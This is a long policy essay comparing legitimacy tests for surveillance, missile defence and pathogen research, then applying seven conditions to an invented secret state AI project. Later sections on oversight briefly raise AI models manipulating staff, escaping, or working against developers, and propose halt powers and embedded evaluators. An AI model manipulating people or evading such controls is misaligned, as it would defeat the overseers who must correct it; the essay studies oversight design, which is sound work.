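Snowden's documents also exposed British surveillance. The deputy prime minister asked the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, to review it. The panel of 13 included three former heads of the intelligence agencies, an investigative journalist and a moral philosopher. In *A Democratic Licence to Operate* (2015) they offered ten tests for any future law that lets the police or intelligence agencies intrude on privacy:

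1. **Rule of law:** intrusion follows clear and open legislation.
2. **Necessity:** it serves an assigned task, and no other practicable means would achieve the aim.
3. **Proportionality:** the seriousness of the harm it prevents matches the degree of intrusion.
4. **Restraint:** intrusion never becomes routine.
5. **Effective oversight:** overseers can investigate and hold ministers to account.
6. **Necessary secrecy:** the public accepts that some of the state's work must be secret.
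7. **Minimal secrecy:** officials openly acknowledge everything else.
8. **Transparency:** any interested citizen can understand how the law applies.
9. **Legislative clarity:** codes of practice approved by Parliament explain the law.
10. **Multilateral collaboration:** other open democracies could harmonise their policies with it.

Parliament and the public were supposed to apply these tests, so no single official could declare that a law had met them. The necessity test resembles the condition in international law that an act be the "only way" to meet a danger, but the word "practicable" gives the government more room to reject an alternative as too slow or expensive. The panel, called the Independent Surveillance Review, also held that consent is the only basis for such powers in an open society.

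The panel faced a version of the secrecy problem that Thompson described. Brooke (2015), a panel member, wrote in *The Independent Surveillance Review Panel* that the panel could not judge whether bulk surveillance worked, because only people with a stake in promoting it had the data. She compared this with letting a drug company keep its clinical trials secret. Her complaint undermines the panel's third test, since nobody can weigh an intrusion against its benefits without knowing what they are. The panel nevertheless accepted that the agencies needed these techniques, according to RUSI's *Independent Surveillance Review Publishes Report*.

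The panel had more success with its proposals on who should approve surveillance. It wanted judges to authorise interception in criminal cases and to scrutinise the warrants that ministers signed on national security grounds. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a senior judge acting as a commissioner must approve a minister's warrant before it takes effect, except in urgent cases. RUSI claims in its *Independent Surveillance Review* that its research directly influenced the drafting of the bill. That is plausible, but David Anderson, the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, had called for judicial approval a month before the panel reported.

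Brick Court Chambers' *Report of Bulk Powers Review published* (2016) explains that, while the bill was before Parliament, the opposition asked for a better answer on whether the bulk powers worked. The government gave Anderson the job of providing one. His team examined some 60 case studies and the intelligence reports behind them, read the agencies' internal documents, and questioned about 85 officials. They asked in particular whether other methods could have achieved the same results.

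Anderson found a proven operational case for three bulk powers: intercepting communications, acquiring data about communications, and holding large datasets about individuals. According to Just Security's summary, he found that alternatives were sometimes available but would have been less effective, more dangerous, more expensive, more intrusive or slower. The agencies had never used the fourth power, bulk equipment interference (hacking many devices at once), and Anderson called the case for it distinct but not yet proven.

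This review gave outsiders some of the evidence that Brooke had lacked. But the agencies supplied the case studies, and a collection of successes can show that a power sometimes helps, but not how often it wastes time or harms innocent people. Liberty (2021), a British civil liberties group, objects that the review established an operational case but drew no conclusion on necessity. It adds that the need for security clearance at short notice favoured reviewers with current or recent ties to the state. Anderson stressed in the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Bulk Powers Review* (2016) that he had looked only at the operational case.

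Parliament adopted Anderson's recommendation of a panel of technical experts to advise on changing technology. It also approved all four powers, including the one he had called unproven. Anderson found a power useful and the American board found one nearly useless, but these findings are compatible because they concerned different programmes. The British powers covered foreign intelligence and cyberattacks, among other things, while the American database held only telephone records and was used only for counterterrorism.

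### Necessary in a democratic society

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and correspondence. A government may interfere with them only under law, for a legitimate aim such as national security, and as far as is "necessary in a democratic society". To decide whether an interference is necessary, the European Court of Human Rights asks whether it meets a pressing need and is proportionate. The court has never taken "necessary" to mean indispensable, and it leaves governments some discretion in judging need and proportionality.

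The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021) shows most clearly how the standard works for mass surveillance. Journalists and campaign groups challenged the British system after Snowden's disclosures. Under that system, the intelligence agencies tapped selected internet cables and copied the traffic that crossed them. Computers then searched the traffic using "selectors", such as an email address, and analysts could read some of the results.

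The court accepted that governments have wide discretion to decide whether they need bulk interception, because hostile networks can use sophisticated technology to avoid detection. It allowed governments less discretion in how they run the interception. It required "end-to-end safeguards", under which officials must assess necessity and proportionality at every stage, a body independent of the government must authorise the operation at the start, and independent people must supervise it and review it afterwards.

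Panopticon's *The Grand Chamber, Bulk Interception and a Curate’s Egg* sets out the eight matters that the court expects national law to define clearly:

- the grounds for interception, and the circumstances in which an agency may intercept a person's communications;
- the procedures for authorising it, and for selecting, examining and using the material;
- precautions for sharing the material, and limits on how long agencies may intercept and store it;
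- independent supervision with power to deal with breaches, and independent review afterwards.

Britain failed on authorisation. A minister alone issued the warrants, and the applications did not list even the categories of selectors analysts would use. Analysts had to record a reason for searching for a named person, but nobody else had to approve the search beforehand. The court unanimously found a breach of Article 8, as CR-online's *EHCR, Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* records. Voorhoof (2021) notes in *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* that the system also breached Article 10, on free expression, by failing to protect journalists' sources.

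The ruling came nearly eight years after the first complaint, and Britain had already replaced the law in question. It still led the government to amend the 2016 act so that an independent commissioner must approve searches of bulk material for confidential journalistic material. Other European governments also now know what their own laws must contain.

Several judges wrote in a separate opinion that the European Court of Human Rights' judgment did not go far enough, for example on the broad grounds for issuing a warrant. A larger gap is that the court mainly examined procedure, so an agency could satisfy all eight requirements even if its surveillance never helped catch a terrorist. Judges can assess a statute more easily than secret intelligence, but this approach leaves out half of the 2008 committee's test. *Machine Learning and Counter-Terrorism* (Robbins, 2021) applies a test with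 more moral substance to bulk collection, requiring just cause, proportionality, right intention and proper authority, the last of which Floyd dropped.

### The Nitze criteria for missile defence

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called for a defence that could make nuclear missiles obsolete, and the Strategic Defense Initiative followed. Critics feared that the Soviet Union would respond by building more missiles. In February 1985 Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control, said in a speech in Philadelphia that the United States would deploy such a defence only if it was effective, survivable and cost-effective at the margin. Survivable meant that the enemy could not easily destroy it first. Cost-effective at the margin meant that adding to the defence cost less than the extra weapons or countermeasures needed to overcome it.

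Survivability matters most in a crisis. If a few shots could disable a defence that depended on satellites, both sides would have a reason to shoot early. The cost condition concerns the longer arms race. If defence is cheaper to extend than to defeat, a rival wastes money by adding missiles and may agree to limits. If offence is cheaper, each new interceptor gives the rival a reason to build more. Nitze's condition expresses in terms of cost Jervis's point that security dilemmas are worst when attack has the advantage.

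Suppose, for example, that an interceptor destroys its target 70% of the time and the defender wants at least a 90% chance of stopping each warhead. The chance that two interceptors both miss is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, so firing two gives a 91% chance of stopping the warhead. The attacker then adds one missile, with or without decoys that the defender cannot tell from the warhead. All prices in this example are invented.

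| What the attacker adds | Attacker's cost | Interceptors needed | Defender's cost at $30 million each | Defender's cost at $4 million each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One warhead | $40 million | 2 | $60 million | $8 million |
| One warhead, four decoys | $45 million | 10 | $300 million | $40 million |
| One warhead, nine decoys | $50 million | 20 | $600 million | $80 million |

The defence fails the test in every case at $30 million per interceptor, but at $4 million it passes until the attacker adds nine decoys. A sensor that could recognise decoys would therefore help more than a modest cut in the price of interceptors. The calculation is also too favourable to the defence, because it assumes that two interceptors fail independently, when a countermeasure that defeats one may well defeat both.

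One objection is that the criterion ignores the value of what the defence protects. Israel's Iron Dome fires interceptors that cost tens of thousands of dollars at rockets that may cost a few hundred, but Israelis reasonably think that saving an apartment block is worth the difference. A rich country might also choose to outspend a poor one. These are good reasons to buy a defence against an enemy with limited means, but they are weaker against a rival that can afford to keep adding missiles, since the defender will then pay more and more without becoming safer.

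### What became of the Nitze criteria

Reagan turned the criteria from an informal promise into official policy in May 1985. Later that year, Congress defined them in law and barred deployment of any system that came out of the Strategic Defense Initiative unless the president certified that it was survivable and cost-effective at the margin, and Congress then authorised the money in a separate law.

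No president ever issued the certificate. By 1993, when the Clinton administration closed the initiative, the government had spent about $30 billion on it and deployed nothing. The criteria contributed to this outcome by giving sceptical legislators and scientists a standard to hold the programme to. But the technology was immature, the 1972 treaty with Moscow restricted missile defences, and the Soviet Union had collapsed, so the programme might well have ended the same way without the criteria.

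Congress then dropped survivability and marginal cost as conditions. The National Missile Defense Act of 1999 made it American policy to deploy an effective defence against limited attacks "as soon as is technologically possible". President George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty in 2002 and had interceptors installed in Alaska from 2004, before the whole system had passed a realistic test. The interceptors have hit their targets in little more than half of their intercept tests. Supporters could say that Nitze's cost condition was unnecessary because the system was meant to stop a few North Korean missiles, not the Russian arsenal.

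That defence does not cover the shield Trump ordered in January 2025, now called Golden Dome, which is also meant to stop attacks from equal powers. In May 2025 he put its cost at $175 billion. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the space-based interceptors alone could cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years. Russia and China can respond by building more missiles, which is the situation Nitze had in mind. But Trump's order did not require anyone to show that the shield would be cheaper to extend than to defeat.

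### Research on enhanced pathogens

In 2011, scientists in the Netherlands and the United States altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. They hoped to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. Other scientists feared that the virus might escape or that someone might copy the work. In October 2014, the US government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to transmit through the air.

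The Department of Health and Human Services ended the pause in December 2017 with a framework for what it called enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. These are germs that experiments have made more transmissible or more virulent, and that would probably spread widely among people and cause serious illness or death. The department would fund a proposal to create one only if it met eight criteria:

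1. Independent experts have found the research scientifically sound.
2. The pathogen could credibly become the source of a future human pandemic.
3. The potential benefits to society justify the potential risks.
4. No safer method would answer the same question equally well.
5. The scientists and their institution can do the work safely and respond quickly to accidents.
6. They will communicate the results responsibly.
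7. The funding arrangements allow continuing federal oversight.
8. The research is ethically justifiable.

The second criterion exists because creating a dangerous germ that could never arise naturally would teach scientists little about preparing for natural pandemics. The fourth is a necessity test, which research fails only if a safer method would work as well.

Once scientific reviewers had judged a proposal worth funding, staff at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the prospective funder, decided whether the work was "reasonably anticipated" to create such a pathogen. If so, they sent the proposal to a committee in the department, which made a recommendation. By early 2023 the committee had reviewed only three projects. The department had quietly approved two of them, both on bird flu, and the public learned of this from a 2019 report in *Science*. The department did not publish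 the reviewers' names or their full reasoning.

So few reviews could mean that such research is rare, or that staff sent too little of it to the committee. Experiments on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, which the NIH funded through the American organisation EcoHealth Alliance, supported the second explanation. NIH staff did not expect the altered viruses to be dangerous to people, so the committee never saw the project. One of the viruses then made laboratory mice sicker than the original had. The NIH called this unexpected and said the viruses were too distantly related to the one behind Covid-19 to have caused the pandemic. Still, the case shows how much the review process depended on a forecast by the funder's own staff. In January 2023 Congress's auditors recommended that the department define "reasonably anticipated".

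The Biden administration published a broader policy in May 2024, to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May 2025, Trump signed an executive order telling the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days. The order cut off federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight, and suspended funding for such research in the United States at least until the new policy was complete. Scientists who broke the rules could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. That summer the NIH suspended dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis.

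The order therefore reversed the 2017 framework's approach, under which a scientist who met the criteria could expect funding for risky work, by stopping the work until the government decides the rules. That is a defensible response to a pathogen that might kill millions, but tuberculosis researchers had reason to complain, since they could lose money without any finding that their own experiments were too dangerous. The White House missed the September 2025 deadline for the new policy and still had not completed it at the end of that year. The order has no expiry date, so as of late 2026 the suspension will lift only when that policy is complete. The order also asked for a strategy on research without federal funding, which the 2017 framework had not covered, but officials said they might need new legislation to control such research.

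### Who decides, when, on what evidence and with what power

The main differences between the fields come down to four points.

| | Surveillance | Missile defence | Pathogen research |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who applies the test** | Agencies and ministers, then courts, independent reviewers and legislators | The president, who certifies to Congress | The funder's staff, then a committee in the same department |
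| **When** | Before each warrant, but often years after a programme begins | After research, before deployment | Before funding; in 2025, also during the work |
| **On what evidence** | Secret files, mostly from the agencies | Technical tests, costs and guesses about the rival's response | Predictions of what an experiment will create |
| **With what power** | Courts can refuse or strike down; reviewers can only advise | Congress can withhold money or drop the test | The government can refuse or suspend its own funding |

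In all three fields, the people who wanted the programme took the first and often decisive step in applying the test. NIH staff decided whether the pathogen test applied, and a president who wanted missile defence would have certified his own system. This saves time and uses the people who know most, but a weak case may never reach anyone with a reason to doubt it. The oversight board did better because its members had no stake in the telephone programme and could read the files.

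Before a programme starts, reviewers have only forecasts, and a forecast about a virus or a Soviet reaction can easily be wrong. If they wait for results, agencies and contractors will already depend on the programme. The telephone records had been in use for 12 years when the board found that they had achieved almost nothing. Waiting is tolerable if officials can delete a database, but it is a poor way to learn whether a laboratory can contain a new virus, because an escape may be impossible to reverse.

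The most useful tests of evidence required comparing the programme with an alternative or with having no programme. The board asked what investigators would have learned without the records, and Nitze asked what the other side would do next. Neither question can be answered by citing a list of successes or a successful interception on a test range. The pathogen criteria also require a comparison with safer methods, but outsiders could rarely check how the department had made that comparison.

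Formal power mattered less than one might expect. The board had no formal power, but its findings reached Congress shortly before a court ruling and a deadline that forced a vote. The Nitze criteria had the force of law, but they did not constrain a later Congress that wanted missile defence. The 2025 order on pathogens stopped work at once, but it relied on a broad definition and a policy that did not yet exist, so it gave no quick way to distinguish experiments that might start a pandemic from those that might help cure tuberculosis.

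## Applying a legitimacy test to a state AI programme

A legitimacy test is a stated set of conditions that a programme must meet before a government may start or continue it. The tests for surveillance, missile defence and pathogen research each cover part of what matters for AI. Combined with Floyd's criteria for exceptional measures, the principles of just preparation and the theories of legitimacy, they yield seven conditions:

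1. There is good evidence of a specific threat, grave and likely enough to warrant this programme.
2. The programme would reduce that threat even after rivals respond to it.
3. No less harmful course would work about as well.
4. The expected good outweighs the expected harm, including accidents and harm to foreigners.
5. The people with the right to decide have approved it, and knew the main facts when they did.
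6. Independent overseers can see the work and stop it.
7. Approval expires, and the state has a workable way to undo what it has done.

A programme has to meet all seven, because success on one can't make up for failure on another.

### An invented case

This case and its figures are invented. A democratic government wants to merge three private AI laboratories into a single secret project. Its intelligence service estimates a 30% chance that a rival state will gain a decisive strategic advantage within three years, and a 50% chance that a rival with that advantage would subjugate other countries.

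The project's planners expect the merger to cut the 30% to 20%, because the laboratories could pool their chips and researchers. Safety researchers at the laboratories estimate a 2% chance of a catastrophic loss of control over the same three years if the laboratories stay separate, and a 5% chance if they merge and work at full speed. The president plans to order the merger under emergency powers, tell four senior legislators and hide the cost in the defence budget.

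### Threat and effectiveness

The 30% figure is a forecast, so its reliability depends on how the service reached it. It should rest on evidence of the rival's capabilities and intentions, as Floyd's first criterion requires, and a second team with nothing to gain from the merger should get a similar figure from the same raw reports. The government fails this condition if the figure rests on the rival's speeches, or if analysts assumed that whoever is ahead in three years will be able to dominate everyone else.

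If the 30% estimate holds up, the chance of subjugation is 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%, which is serious enough to make a central project worth considering. If the estimate were 5%, the chance would be 2.5%. The government should still act, since people insure their houses against much smaller risks, but better security at the laboratories and more spying would be a more fitting response than a merger.

Even by the planners' figures, the merger would remove only a third of the danger. Those figures are credible only if the planners have worked out what the rival would do when it discovered the project. If the rival sped up until its chance was back at 30%, the merger would have gained nothing. The planners could support their forecast by having the laboratories pool their chips for one training run, then letting government hackers try to steal the resulting model. They would fail the condition if they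 had counted the chips but not the researchers who would resign rather than work in secret.

### Alternatives

The president in the invented case has not tried any alternative, so the merger fails here however serious the threat is. For the merger to pass, the government would have to show that securing each laboratory separately would leave the danger close to 30%, and that the rival either had refused a fair offer of mutual inspection or could cheat without getting caught.

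Suppose a verifiable agreement is available. Inspectors would reduce the rival's chance of gaining a decisive advantage to 15%, and because both sides would slow down, the chance of losing control at home would fall to 1%. Both risks would then be lower under the agreement than under the merger, so the merger fails the legitimacy test even if every legislator supports it.

Whether an agreement is verifiable depends on how long inspectors need to detect cheating and how long a cheat needs to win. If inspectors would notice a hidden training run within a month and the run would take six months, the other side would have time to respond. Belfield describes one method in which auditors send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be busy with an unreported run. The auditors don't learn what the chip is computing.

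A government that says inspection can't work should have funded research into whether it can. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that an American project include a team at one of the Energy Department's national laboratories to develop inspection methods. The team would work outside the project's secret core, so its staff would need less strict clearances and could work with foreign scientists.

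### Proportionality

In a rough comparison using the invented figures, the secret merger lowers the chance of subjugation by 5 percentage points, from 15% to 10%, but raises the chance of losing control by 3 points. It is therefore worth doing only if losing control would be less than about 1.7 times as bad as subjugation. The table repeats the calculation for the variations. At 5%, the merger is still assumed to cut the rival's chance by a third. In the public and allied version, the rival is forewarned and allies slow some decisions, so the rival's chance falls only to 22%, but outside experts catch more mistakes and the chance of losing control rises only to 3%.

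| Version | Fall in chance of subjugation | Rise in chance of losing control | Worth doing only if losing control is less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret, rival at 30% | 5 points | 3 points | 1.7 times as bad |
| Secret, rival at 5% | 0.8 points | 3 points | 0.3 times as bad |
| Secret, compared with the agreement | None (2.5 points worse) | 4 points | Never worth doing |
| Public and allied, rival at 30% | 4 points | 1 point | 4 times as bad |

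Someone who expects subjugation to last forever might think it nearly as bad as a catastrophe that killed most people, and so accept the secret merger at 30%. Most people would probably consider the catastrophe more than 1.7 times as bad as subjugation, since a conquered people may one day be free. The calculation also leaves out the risks that the merger provokes a war or gives the president too much power at home, both of which count against it.

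The test should count the benefits and risks to foreigners separately. The merger would protect some of them from the rival, but all of them would share the risk of an accident, and a state may not accept their deaths in exchange for its own citizens' safety. To pass the test, the government should have people who don't want the project estimate the accident risk, and let foreigners challenge that estimate. The government fails if the only estimate comes from the team that will build the system.

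Nobody can really measure the difference between 2% and 5%, but the calculation is still useful because it shows which guess matters most. If the secret merger raised the chance of losing control by one point instead of three, it would be worth doing even if losing control were nearly five times as bad as subjugation. The government would learn more from a few months of safety testing than from slightly refining its estimate of the rival.

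### Authority, oversight and ending

A classified order and a briefing for four legislators would fail the authority condition at both 30% and 90%. To pass, the government needs a public law that sets out the project's purpose, its maximum cost and the level of risk it may run. Legislators must also see the safety researchers' estimates before they vote. The public and allied version can pass if each member's parliament votes on those terms, though people in other countries would still have no say.

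Overseers must come from outside the project's chain of command and have the power to read any of its files and halt a training run. If the president can dismiss them for using these powers, or if they see only summaries written by the project's managers, the government fails the oversight condition.

The project would be hard to end because a merger is difficult to reverse. After two years, the laboratories' staff, computers and models would be so mixed that a legislature that voted to close the project might have nothing to return to the companies. The government could pass this part of the test by keeping the three companies as legal entities, storing a copy of each one's earlier models with an independent custodian and guaranteeing employees the right to return. It would fail if its only plan for ending the project were to review it later.

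The secret merger at 30% therefore fails on alternatives, authority, oversight and ending, and probably on proportionality. At 5% it also fails on the threat. The public and allied project could pass if the government has first tried inspection and better security, and accepts real oversight and an end date.

### Where the three justifications disagree

| Version | Necessity | Order | Legitimacy |
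|---|---|---|---|
| Secret, rival at 30% | No: the danger is uncertain and nobody has tried the alternatives | Supports inspecting laboratories and halting dangerous work, but not a merger | No: almost nobody approved it |
| Secret, rival at 5% | Clearly no | Same as at 30% | No, for the same reason |
| Agreement on offer | No: there is another way | Favours the agreement, which reassures both sides | Legislators may choose, but owe foreigners an answer |
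| Public and allied, rival at 30% | No plea needed at home; still fails for wrongs to outsiders | Better checks at home, possibly more alarm abroad | Probably yes for members' citizens |

The order argument leads to the same conclusion at 5% as at 30%, because a state has to protect people from a reckless laboratory at home whatever foreign governments are doing. A minister who cites order therefore can't use the rival's progress to justify going further.

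The public version can be legitimate even if it isn't necessary. Once a legislature has voted to merge the companies and compensate their owners, the government is doing nothing unlawful at home, so it doesn't need necessity as an excuse. A programme can also be necessary without being legitimate, as when the estimate is 90%, the rival is weeks from success and the legislature can't meet in time. The president might then be morally excused for starting without a vote, but would have no right to continue without one.

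### Who approves, and when

The government has to meet the conditions more than once, because legislators can judge the threat and the alternatives at the start, but nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. One way to divide the decisions is:

| Stage | Who approves | Main evidence | When approval lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The legislature in an open vote, and each ally's parliament in an allied project | Two independent threat estimates and a record of the alternatives tried | After a year, or when a listed event occurs |
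| Scaling: each much larger training run, and use of the model inside the project | An expert board, after independent evaluators have reported | A documented argument that this run or use is safe | When the run ends, or the model shows an ability nobody had planned for |
| Deployment: military or public use | The legislature, for each new kind of use | Tests in the conditions of that use | After six months, or when the model changes |

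Courts have a smaller role. They can decide whether the project has stayed within the law that governs it, whether the companies have received fair compensation, and whether an engineer may challenge an order to stay silent. But judges have no special skill in estimating whether a model will escape. Evaluators have that skill but are unelected, so they should report their findings and leave the decision to a board that the legislature has empowered.

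The one-year limit is arbitrary, and legislators afraid of a rival may renew it every time. The law should therefore also list events that end approval automatically, such as a serious escape or inspectors confirming that the rival has stopped. Any renewal should require a new threat estimate.

Hastings-Woodhouse's most detailed proposal, on scaling, is for an act of Congress to create a civilian-led board of technical experts who can forbid a training run. The four physicists on the Interim Committee's scientific panel, who advised on the atomic bomb in 1945, had no such power. They were not full members of the committee, and nobody had to follow their advice. The new board would vote before a model's main training, before the later training that refines its behaviour, before anyone in the project used it, and whenever it got access to new systems. Each step would need a supermajority.

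Between votes, any technical employee could have a training run halted immediately, and keeping it halted would need approval from increasingly senior people. The official who carried out the halt would not interact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. A separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint and take no part in managing the risk.

This would go far towards meeting the oversight condition. But Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a government should centralise AI development at all, so her design does not cover the decision that matters most for authority. She would also let the board set the acceptable level of risk, but how much danger the public should bear is a value judgement. She herself separates estimating risk from managing it because managing it involves such judgements, which suggests that the legislature should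 set the limit. The experts would then judge whether a particular run stayed within it.

Under Belfield's proposals, private companies would first have to notify the government of a large training run, later submit a written argument that it was safe, and eventually get a regulator's approval, as for a rocket launch. A company that refused would lose access to advanced chips. That threat would be less convincing against a government's own project, because the project's supporters would control the chip supply. The legislature would therefore have to rely on its control of the budget.

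### Embedded evaluators and safety cases

The leading laboratories have begun to accept parts of such a system voluntarily. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders with an employee's level of access who check whether a company follows the safety practices it claims to follow. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quoted him as saying that these evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match the commitment.

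The terms took longer to settle. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* carried a Reuters report that, on 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports.

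Anthropic then agreed fairly strong terms with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, but they can't see customer data or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks and incidents. It can redact narrowly defined details, but METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the hidden details. Newer evaluators get less access, and some need Anthropic's permission to publish.

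OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months to look for signs that models work against their developers. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI can often approve the members of the assessors' teams and choose which staff they speak to.

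Access is not enough if evaluators have too much to read. Mother Jones also reported that the three outside researchers who investigated the July attack on Hugging Face spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them said the agents' work was often wrong or overconfident. A state project would need many more than six evaluators.

The other commitment concerns safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Builders of aircraft and nuclear plants have long used them. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) continues. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because new abilities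 emerge with each generation of AI. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* pointed out that the guidelines did not cover deployment. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before its release.

OpenAI is right to be modest about its safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* finds significant limitations in how AI alignment researchers have borrowed the method from other industries. American regulators expect reactor designers to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years, and nobody can yet support such a figure for an advanced model. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts this and concludes that a project that insists on safety cases will probably have to pause.

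That conclusion creates a problem for the planners in the invented case, because their prediction that the merger would cut the rival's chance to 20% assumed work at full speed. If they promise to stop whenever they can't make a safety case, they have to revise that prediction to account for the delays.

The laboratories' commitments mainly concern oversight and the risk of accidents. They don't establish that a foreign threat is real or that anyone has consented to the programme. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes OpenAI as saying that any move to AI that improves itself without people must depend on "informed democratic choices", but an evaluator's report can only inform those choices. A state project could copy the terms Anthropic gave METR, but it should let the legislature choose the evaluators, since a project that picks its own can avoid the most critical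 ones.

Voluntary commitments can also be withdrawn. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legislation that covers risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and the overall pace of development. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he had proposed in June that a government agency be able to block or withdraw dangerous models, much as aviation regulators ground unsafe aircraft. Such an agency would need to be independent of the president to restrain a project the president wanted.

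### Would the test become a formality?

Past experience gives reason to worry. Staff at the National Institutes of Health sent only three projects to the committee on enhanced pathogens in about five years. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that anyone could write a rule for AI risk reports that a determined company couldn't game. He says Anthropic has written one safety framework to satisfy California law and keeps another that it takes seriously.

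The best protection is to write down what would count as failure before anyone sees the results. In the invented case, the legislature could decide in advance to reject the merger if the second threat estimate was below 10%, or if the safety researchers put the chance of losing control above 3%. The researchers' estimate was 5%, so under that rule the legislature would reject the merger without further argument. Auditors should also check a sample of the board's approvals against the original files. Legislators who badly wanted the project could still override their own limit, but they would have to do so in a public vote.

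### Can anyone check secret evidence?

The public can't see how the intelligence service arrived at its 30% estimate, and publishing its sources might get them killed. But the government can publish how high the estimate must be to justify the project. For someone who thinks losing control would be twice as bad as subjugation, the secret merger is worth doing only if the rival's chance is above 36%, and the public, allied version only if that chance is above 15%. Everyone can debate that threshold. Reviewers with security clearance then only have to decide whether the evidence supports a figure above it, which is easier than agreeing on an exact number.

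Reviewers can still be wrong along with everyone else. Before the Iraq war, members of Congress could read the classified estimate of Iraq's weapons, but the estimate was wrong. The second team should therefore try to disprove the first team's conclusion. METR's right to dispute a redaction in public would also help here, because citizens would at least learn that a reviewer thought the government was hiding something important.

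### Is there time?

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a day to say hello. He writes that in four years AI went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. OpenAI acknowledges that its safety requirements slow its releases.

A six-week debate would take about 4% of the three years in the invented case, and the government could use those weeks for lawful preparation, such as securing the laboratories. Emergencies need a faster route, and governments know how to build one. Hastings-Woodhouse cites the American system for urgent intelligence warnings, set up in 1959. In its first year, the system cut the time warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

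The objection gets stronger if AI takes over AI research and months of progress take only days. A board that meets monthly would then be useless, so each approval should cover a fixed increase in computing power or in the AI's abilities, and the project should stop automatically when it reaches that limit. If the project's leaders say they can't wait for the board even at that limit, they are admitting that nobody can supervise the work at that speed, and the board should refuse approval.

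### What if rivals apply no test?

A rival that ignores safety and asks nobody's permission may move faster. The intelligence service should already have allowed for this when it estimated the 30%, so officials can't count it again as a reason to skip the test. If meeting the conditions would slow the project down, the comparison should include that delay too. If the delay meant that the merger cut the rival's chance only to 25% instead of 20%, the gain would fall from 5 percentage points to 2.5, and the government would have good reason to drop any step that took months and produced little information.

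A rival government's misconduct would not give a government reason to drop the vote or the estimate of harm to foreigners, because it owes these to its own citizens and to the people it puts at risk. Applying the test openly may also reassure the rival, since a published limit and outside evaluators provide some evidence that the project is not a bid for domination. A rival that skips its own safety tests is also more likely to lose control of what it builds, and racing against it would add to that danger.
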